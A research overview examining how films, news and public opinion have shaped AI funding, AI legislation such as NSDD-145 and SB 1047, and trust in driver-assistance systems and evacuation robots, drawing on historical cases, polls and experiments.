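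Haigh rejects the idea of a 1970s AI winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). He points to membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the middle of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared increasingly often in English-language books during the 1970s.

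These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but they don't measure funding. Joining a society costs little, and a student can do it without a research grant. Computer science as a whole was also growing fast. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier, so the number grew to about two and a half times its size every five years. The AI group grew only slightly faster than that, so some of its growth was probably due to the growth of computing in general.

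Some laboratories did lose funding, but the Lighthill report was probably not the main cause. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funding from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. If so, the report was partly a result of the decision to cut funding.

The American cuts have an earlier explanation. In a budget law for 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from paying for basic research. It dropped the rule a year later, but military officials kept asking for practical results. DARPA's total budget, adjusted for inflation, fell from 1970 to 1976, a decline that began three years before Lighthill's report.

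Disappointment with AI still played a part. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, refused to approve projects without clear goals and deadlines, and he cut speech research sharply when it missed its targets. Basic research's share of the computing office's money fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to about 40% by the end of his directorship in 1977.

The two accounts describe different people. DARPA had given most of its AI money to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and their researchers felt the cuts most. They were also the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches, so later historians heard a great deal about their troubles. Haigh's figures cover the many students and researchers elsewhere who had never had a large DARPA contract to lose. Yearly totals of AI grants from every agency would show how AI funding changed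 in the 1970s, and Haigh calls his count a first step.

There is much better evidence for the slump after 1987. References to AI in books fell by more than two-thirds between their peak in the late 1980s and 2010. But South Korea's AI funding and publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

### Fiction as a working model

Films may also help to raise money by making an invention look finished. David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with filmmakers, calls such an invention a "diegetic prototype" ("diegetic" means existing inside the story). An engineer who wants funding usually needs a working model, which is expensive and may break down in front of investors. In a film, the device works, the characters need it, and millions of people can see them use it.

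His clearest example is the computer in *Minority Report* (2002), which Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air. John Underkoffler, who designed it for the film, had already done similar research at MIT. After the release, the defence company Raytheon worked with him on a version for the American military, and he went on to found a company that sold such systems. The film seems to have attracted money by advertising research that already existed.

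Another of Kirby's examples is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film in which virtual reality turns a gentle gardener into a murderous genius. It still increased enthusiasm for virtual reality, perhaps because audiences remembered the technology's abilities more than the film's warning. The market for virtual-reality products collapsed in the mid-1990s, when the real headsets turned out to be crude and uncomfortable. Kirby selected both of these historical examples, and neither is about AI. Many films with impressive inventions have attracted no investment.

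The evidence for AI is weaker. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, advised on the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), but no funding is known to have followed from the film. Fiction did influence how at least one important official saw his work. Stephen Squires, who directed DARPA's computing research in the early 1990s, told Roland and Shiman that the world was in a "Seldon crisis", which in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels is a turning point that a civilisation must survive to escape a dark age. The novels may have given Squires a sense of mission, but nothing in their history suggests that fiction decided which projects he funded.

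### Fear that paid for safety research

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could wipe them out while pursuing a badly chosen goal. The following month Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The projects included work on teaching machines what people want, making programs explain their decisions and keeping weapons under human control. One of the largest grants, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre that Bostrom would lead.

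Of the cases here, this one links fear to funding most directly, because one frightened donor explained his reasons in public. Musk's fear probably did not start with Bostrom's book, though. In a television interview in June 2014, before the book came out, he said he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, and mentioned *The Terminator*. He may have got the idea from the film, or used it as a quick way to explain himself, as the Budapest students did. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained that the Terminator scenario distracted from the real problems.

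These sums were small compared with the £400 million that Google reportedly paid for one AI company, DeepMind, in January 2014. Fear also helped to fund AI development. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit, partly because they worried about what would happen if one company controlled AI. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors eventually gave about $135 million. OpenAI later took billions from Microsoft and released ChatGPT, which started the present investment boom. Musk's fear therefore helped to create a small field of safety research, as well as one of the companies that safety researchers worry about most.

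### Investors and the public mood

Since ChatGPT appeared, investment in AI has grown enormously while Americans' opinion of it has worsened. An AI company made the largest share sale on record five months after Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raised about $81 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported. That is about eighty times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years, or roughly thirty times after adjusting for inflation. The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the sale price within a week and stood about 45% above it on 4 December, according to Fortune.

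Investors can ignore unfavorable polls because they are buying a share of future profits, and people who dislike AI still pay for it. An AI company, like a robotaxi company, can manage with a minority of willing customers. Even when General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, it gave commercial reasons. Alarming articles do lower support for developing AI in experiments, but the participants don't decide how much capital an AI company can raise.

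Vivid stories may still affect investors directly. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have crashed. The next day, shares in several companies named in the memo, including the delivery firm DoorDash and the card company American Express, fell sharply, and journalists blamed the memo.

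That explanation is plausible, because the named companies fell further than the market as a whole. But President Trump had announced new tariffs over the same weekend, and investors had been selling shares in companies threatened by AI for weeks. The memo also named companies that looked vulnerable, and these might have fallen anyway on a day of bad news. It contained no new facts about any company, so if it moved prices, it did so by making a possible future easier to imagine. A single day's trading can't show how much of the fall the memo caused.

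Even if the memo caused the fall, it did not necessarily reduce the money available for AI. People with this kind of fear expect AI to work extremely well, so an investor who believed the memo had good reason to sell DoorDash and equally good reason to buy shares in the companies building the agents.

Public hostility is more likely to affect AI companies through their need for land and electricity. In the Annenberg survey, even most heavy users of AI opposed new data centres in their area.

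## Do films, news and public opinion change the law on AI?

Local anger about a data centre stops construction only if someone with legal power, such as a planning board, legislature or governor, acts on it. Films and news might influence these officials directly, as when a president watches a film and asks for action. Lobbyists might also use stories to get legislators' attention. Or films and news might worry voters, who then push their representatives to make rules.

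### A president watches *WarGames*

On Saturday 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, which had opened the day before, at Camp David, the presidential retreat. In the film, a teenager dials into an American military computer, thinks he is playing a game and almost starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan retold the plot the following Wednesday at a meeting about nuclear missiles with cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress. He put down his notes to do so, then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

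After fifteen months of memos and meetings, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. It was the first national policy on protecting computers from intruders. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing the government's computers and telephone lines. The directive covered sensitive information as well as official secrets, and a second directive soon extended the NSA's role to computers outside the government.

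Many members of Congress did not want a spy agency in that position. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the effort to pass the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made a standards agency in the Department of Commerce responsible for unclassified civilian systems and left the NSA to provide technical advice. It took Congress a little over three years to overturn the most controversial part of the policy.

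Experts had known about the problem long before Reagan did. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned that a skilled intruder could move freely through a computer network, but the officials building the Pentagon's first network put the matter off. In 1980 Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, the screenwriters of *WarGames*, asked Ware whether a boy with a telephone could reach a military computer. Ware said yes, because officers who wanted to work from home left lines open. His warning reached Reagan through the film, after officials had failed for sixteen years to pass it on to a president.

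Few films reach the White House as easily as *WarGames* did. Lasker explains in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. His parents had often invited the Reagans to dinner when he was a child.

The directive might have come without the film. The Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. On 29 August 1983, a small group started meeting to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, according to a note dated 7 September that is attached to the CIA's copy of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive. The group worked from an NSA draft, and the note doesn't mention Reagan's question. An NSA official later wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according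 to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an account of the dispute by the American privacy group EPIC.

But the group first met twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and the CIA note describes including computers as a significant change to the old policy. Reagan's question may have caused that change or given the NSA a good moment to propose something it already wanted. The film probably explains the president's interest and perhaps the timing, but the NSA's interests better explain what the directive contained.

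According to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*, a 1983 congressional hearing on computer security opened with a clip from *WarGames* in which the hero changes a school grade, which Representative Dan Glickman called "a sequence I'm told is quite realistic". Congress passed its first law against hacking in 1984. But a House subcommittee had already held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, nine months before the film opened. In the summer of 1983 the press was also full of stories about the 414s, Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into real computers. BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's article on the case, argues that these hackers led to the law. The hearings drew on both the film and the real hackers, so there is no way to separate their effects.

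Not every film Reagan saw influenced his policies. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched *WarGames* with him, told MEL Magazine that Reagan had settled his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before the Camp David screenings.

### Frankenstein and *Mission: Impossible*

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 138 for *Civil law rules on robotics*, a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose a law on robots that would cover, among other things, who should pay when one causes harm. Its preamble opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It also cites Asimov's laws, treating them as duties for people who design, make and operate robots because nobody can turn the laws into computer code. A comment in *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, said it was hard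 to know whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators.

Mentioning a novel in a preamble is weak evidence that the novel affected the rules, since driverless cars and surgical robots raise questions about liability anyway. Fiction more plausibly influenced a proposal to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which could themselves owe damages. In 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, attributing the proposal partly to "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". But the proposal also had a precedent in ordinary law, which treats companies as legal persons.

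The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its 2022 proposal on AI liability covered claims against companies and other people, and it withdrew that proposal in 2025. Europeans' most widely shared fear was for their jobs, but this had little effect in Parliament. The legal news site JD Supra noted that the majority refused to include the concerns about workers raised by the member who drafted the report.

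In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that day, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

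Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had said something weaker, and the rest of the report gives the film little importance. Biden had spent months meeting scientists, executives and campaigners. The cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had the president's science advisers. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard a program copy a voice from three seconds of sound. The possibility of such fakes led him to make labelling AI-generated material a priority, so Boak and O'Brien give a cause unrelated to the film for that part of the order.

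The order's fate depended on who was president. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Stories in a legislator's inbox

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested whether lobbyists do better with stories or with facts in Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six emails inviting the legislator to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. One story was about competition with China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly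 arrested after facial-recognition software matched him to a thief.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks and webinar registrations. Engagement was 34% higher with a story and 28% higher with expert information than with the plain description. They treat the story and the expert information as equally effective. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. They were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any AI law, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions.

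Because Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random, the result is good evidence that both stories and facts attract attention. The percentages are relative. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would mean 34 more. A click also doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and in many offices an assistant probably read the email. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators knew much about AI. In their summary for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff advise campaigners not to underestimate stories, and their results support the same advice about fact sheets.

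Experiments on topics other than AI give mixed results on whether stories influence lawmakers. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on drug addiction, in which personal stories seemed to help get attention. But attention may not lead to support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

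Politicians may care more about how widespread a problem is than about individual stories. About four weeks before an election, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed party candidates to offer a report on climate change or schools. They randomly varied whether the email promised statistics, public opinion, news stories or the views of rival parties. Candidates clicked most often when it promised statistics or public opinion, according to *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of the study. If legislators treat AI the same way, a frightening news story may influence them mainly by changing public opinion.

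### What voters say they want

Polls from autumn 2026 found that large majorities favoured rules on AI. Besides the 86% who wanted independent safety standards, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

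ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In the same survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65% a high risk to many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Lawmakers who want to respond to public concern therefore have more support for rules on hacking and jobs than for rules on extinction.

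These majorities are hard to translate into laws. Almost everyone can support "guardrails" while disagreeing about what they should be, and the only downside of safety standards that Quinnipiac mentioned was slower development. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned higher prices or falling behind China. News may not have created much of this support. In experiments, alarming articles raise it only slightly, and calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not make Americans more opposed to them.

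In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether politicians could turn this concern into action. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and region. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or a statement by a fictional politician. An optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI and automation, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two.

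Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how far each statement moved the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want action but no more willing to sign a petition about it. Battiston and colleagues think this is why parties have avoided the subject, since a politician who talks about AI wins agreement but not active supporters. They also found that statements weakened people's earlier views, so AI would be a poor issue for a party that wants to divide voters.

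Respondents could choose among three real petitions on Change.org, one for each point of view. In the group that read nothing, 45% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Some people probably lost interest because the link came so late, but the gap is still a reason not to treat poll answers as political pressure. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of the statements on policy preferences.

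The survey took place in 2024, and AI has become more prominent since, so a statement that failed to mobilise people then might do better now. Americans may also be starting to divide by party over AI, which would give politicians more reason to campaign on it. In the October 2026 poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examine this change through a survey of 129 state legislators and the history of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe early AI policymaking as bipartisan in appearance.

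### Has the law followed?

Public opposition has had its clearest effects on local decisions. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after hundreds of residents protested. Four months later the council of Chandler, also in Arizona, unanimously rejected another, although former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it. These councils answer to a small number of voters. The residents who came to the meetings had an immediate interest in noise, water and electricity bills, and may not have cared much about AI itself.

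Even a local vote may not be final. The Tucson developer took its project outside the city limits. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, turned down a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in September 2025. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the vote, as Fortune reported in 2026.

State legislatures have passed many AI laws, but the strictest proposals have had trouble. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic dangers and made the developers liable for some harms. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainment figures asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious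 incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. About one in four state AI bills only orders a study, a report or a task force.

Officials can also act without a new law, as when California barred Waymo from freeways after several incidents.

Congress has agreed on little AI legislation. Its main success is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake sexual images of her, campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The bill had the advantages of a true story with a named victim and support from Meta, Google and other large companies. Storytellers also supported SB 1047, but most of the industry opposed it.

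In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote is consistent with public opinion, but state governors and attorneys general of both parties had also lobbied against the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of powerful AI systems.

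The White House has moved away from what most people say they want. According to ABC News, Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and, after meeting technology executives in September 2026, said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll published the day after the meeting, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Elections should be the strongest link between opinion and law, but the congressional elections of November 2026 are a poor test of that link. Candidates also differed on prices, immigration and the president, so a candidate's win is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Campaign money makes the results even harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates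 who favoured strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Even in a district where AI was a major issue, it would be hard to separate voters' own views from the influence of advertising.

### Bad rules or overdue ones?

Critics of AI regulation argue that frightened people demand bad laws. The Consumer Federation of America, which disagrees with the policy analyst Adam Thierer, quotes him as saying that California and New York want "European-style technology mandates". The policies that followed *WarGames* give critics some support. The directive that followed the film gave the NSA more power than Congress would accept. Lawmakers widened the 1984 hacking law several times, until prosecutors could argue that someone broke it by using a work computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like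 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) praises the film's influence but calls the law "deeply flawed".

However, Vessey's staff confirmed within a week that the danger shown in *WarGames* was real, and doing nothing would have left military computers open to intruders. The directive's flaws came mostly from its drafting, which was done by officials and intelligence experts rather than frightened voters.

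Supporters of regulation see public concern as a counterweight to AI companies, which have lobbyists, campaign money and better information than legislators do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy and found that average citizens' opinions had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and interest groups. Other researchers replied that middle-income and wealthy Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, so the two groups usually won or lost together. AI safety standards could be an exception if the public wants them and powerful companies don't. But politicians do respond to voters to some extent. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, found that state legislators' priorities followed both their constituents and national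 politicians, and that the most politically engaged supporters of each party had the most influence.

Voters can push a subject onto the agenda without knowing what a good rule would be. Only 24% of the people whom Battiston and colleagues asked knew that chatbots work by prediction. All three political statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for the same policies on regulation, education and redistribution, so people wanted politicians to act but had no clear idea of what they should do. That leaves the details to whoever writes the bill. The NSA supplied the draft of the 1984 directive. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on rules for powerful AI, and their report shaped SB 53. Some companies accepted the law, and Anthropic endorsed it. Their acceptance could mean that the experts found a workable rule or that the law requires little of companies.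 It took effect only in January 2026, so there has been little time to find out which.

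## When does too much or too little trust in a car or robot cause accidents?

A driver who expects too much of a driver-assistance system may be looking at a phone when the car fails to detect a parked fire engine. A driver who expects too little may switch off a warning that would have prevented a crash. Advertisements, product names and stories could encourage either mistake by changing what people expect.

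### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

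Parasuraman and Riley name two resulting behaviours in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by no longer checking it. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without considering how people will cope with the remaining work.

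A driver who trusts a car moderately everywhere will watch it too closely on a clear motorway and not closely enough at roadworks, even if that level of trust is right on average.

Suppose that a car travelling at 60 miles per hour fails to notice an obstacle once every 100,000 miles, and that the driver then has four seconds to take over. If the driver will accept one crash every 500,000 miles, roughly the American average for crashes that police record, they have to catch four failures out of five. A driver who glances up every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least four, has a 4/*T* chance of looking within four seconds of a failure. Setting 4/*T* equal to 0.8 gives *T* = 5, so the driver must look up every five seconds. A driver who mistakenly believes the car fails less often will look up less often, and so will crash more often than they meant to accept.

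Now suppose the driver believes that the car fails only once every million miles, a tenth of the true rate. Even if they never watched the road, they would expect to crash only once every million miles, half the rate they accept. So they read a book, and actually crash once every 100,000 miles, five times the rate they accept.

Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake in time. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year has an 89% chance of a year without any failure if the car fails every 100,000 miles on average, and a 99% chance if it fails every million. Because a year without failures is almost as likely in both cases, the driver learns very little from it. The calculation errs in the driver's favor, because it assumes that glances take no time and that nobody reacts badly. When failures are this rare, most of what drivers believe about them must come from what they have read or heard.

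### What drivers hear beforehand

In 2018 Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler at the Technical University of Munich tested whether introductory information about a car can change how people drive it. Forty people spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Before the drive, one group received information meant to raise their trust in the car, and the other received information meant to lower it. Both groups could do another task while the car drove, but partway through they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

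The drivers given the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and more at the other task. They took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over, and a car at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 38 metres in that time. Six of the 20 hit the obstacle, compared with none of the 20 in the other group. Chance alone would put all six collisions in the same group only about once in fifty attempts. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the true collision rate among such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

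This is the most direct evidence that a description alone can contribute to a crash, but it has two important limits. People may be more careless in a simulator than on a road because they can't get hurt. The study also had no group with a neutral introduction, so praise may have made one group careless or criticism may have made the other unusually careful. The paper's abstract also reports that the trusting group had higher odds of overruling the car unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence and may be a wording error.

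Later work supports the link between trust and attention. French researchers found that drivers who began with high trust in a self-driving car watched the road less and did other things more than drivers who began with low trust. Trust rose in both groups as they drove.

But trust does not always slow people's reactions. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Drivers' trust in the system had no effect on how they reacted when it failed, but their understanding of how it worked did. This finding and the Munich one could both be right, because a driver can trust adaptive cruise control in general and still know that it may ignore a stationary car. The Munich introductions may have changed what drivers thought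 the car could do as well as how much they trusted it.

In a 2013 study, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology examined how long the effect of a first description lasts. They divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of adaptive cruise control. One description covered all the failures the drivers might meet, an idealised one left them out, and a wrong one added failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

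With experience, all three groups came to understand the system more realistically. But Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports that the idealised description raised trust only at first. Trust then fell steadily as drivers met limitations they hadn't been told about. The more effort people needed to correct their ideas of the system, the less they trusted and accepted it.

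Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to be honest about limitations that customers will soon notice. They have less reason to be honest about rare ones. Beggiato and Krems could put several failures on a short route, but the driver in the earlier calculation might own the car for eight years before encountering one.

### Following a faulty robot

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots took place in a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first performed badly, going into the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled it throughout. While the participants read an article with the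 door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 volunteers followed the robot. In smaller follow-up tests, some volunteers saw the robot stop and an experimenter told them it had broken down, but they still followed it. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people hesitate. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in. The project had only 42 volunteers, most of them college students.

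Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. Even if 15% of the public would refuse to follow such a robot, the chance that all 13 would follow it is about one in eight. The experiment is good evidence that most people would follow such a robot, but not that its earlier mistakes made no difference.

It is also uncertain why participants followed the robot. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that it became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may prefer to hand over responsibility for the decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists less alarming explanations from Robinette and colleagues' paper. Participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought following the robot was part of the experiment. In each case, their behaviour would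 be weak evidence of trust.

Later experiments partly confirm the 2016 result. In Nayyar, Paik and colleagues' *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people in a building, and 95% of them followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Nayyar and colleagues' *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* gives more detail on one part of this project, in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot. That robot had made no earlier mistake, so this part does not test the most surprising 2016 finding, that people followed a robot even after it had made a mistake.

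*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual experiment that measured how many people followed a robot in a simulated emergency. The robot either led them all the way out or directed them to other robots, each pointing towards the next. Some people also saw a crowd running the opposite way.

| What people had seen | Followed a robot that led them out | Followed robots that pointed the way |
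|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, the share of participants who followed the leading robot was 15 percentage points lower if it had made an earlier mistake. The drop was far larger when other people gave participants a reason to doubt the robot. Robinette and colleagues also found in earlier simulations that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

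Participants in a computer simulation aren't frightened by real smoke, so the physical experiment may be closer to a real fire. Wagner, who worked on both, says that attempts to confirm the simulation results in physical experiments have given mixed results. More immersive simulations may be a better guide. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared matched evacuations in virtual reality and in a real building, and found similar exit choices and levels of trust. The evidence so far suggests that people in a convincing emergency usually follow a robot, and that a single earlier mistake by the robot does not stop most of them.

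### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015. It kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also turns corners and responds to traffic lights. Tesla instructs drivers using either system to stay attentive and ready to take over, but critics say the names suggest drivers don't need to.

In 2019 IIHS, the insurers' research body, published a survey of about 2,000 American drivers that tested how the names of driver-assistance systems affect what people think is safe. It asked each person about two of five real systems, chosen at random, and gave the systems' names but not their makers. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot". The figure was no higher than 33% for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Driving Assistant Plus". Six per cent thought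 they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Because the names were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the word itself raises expectations. Tesla objected that the respondents were not Tesla owners, who see warnings and learn from using the system. But owners overestimate such systems too. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Super Cruise has a milder name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, so what a system allows people to do may influence them more than its name.

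The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger reminders to pay attention through a software update. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said the name might lead people to overestimate the system. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

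NHTSA also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It opened one inquiry in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility. Xinhua's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* describes another, opened in October 2025, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The second inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, a first stage that can lead to a recall.

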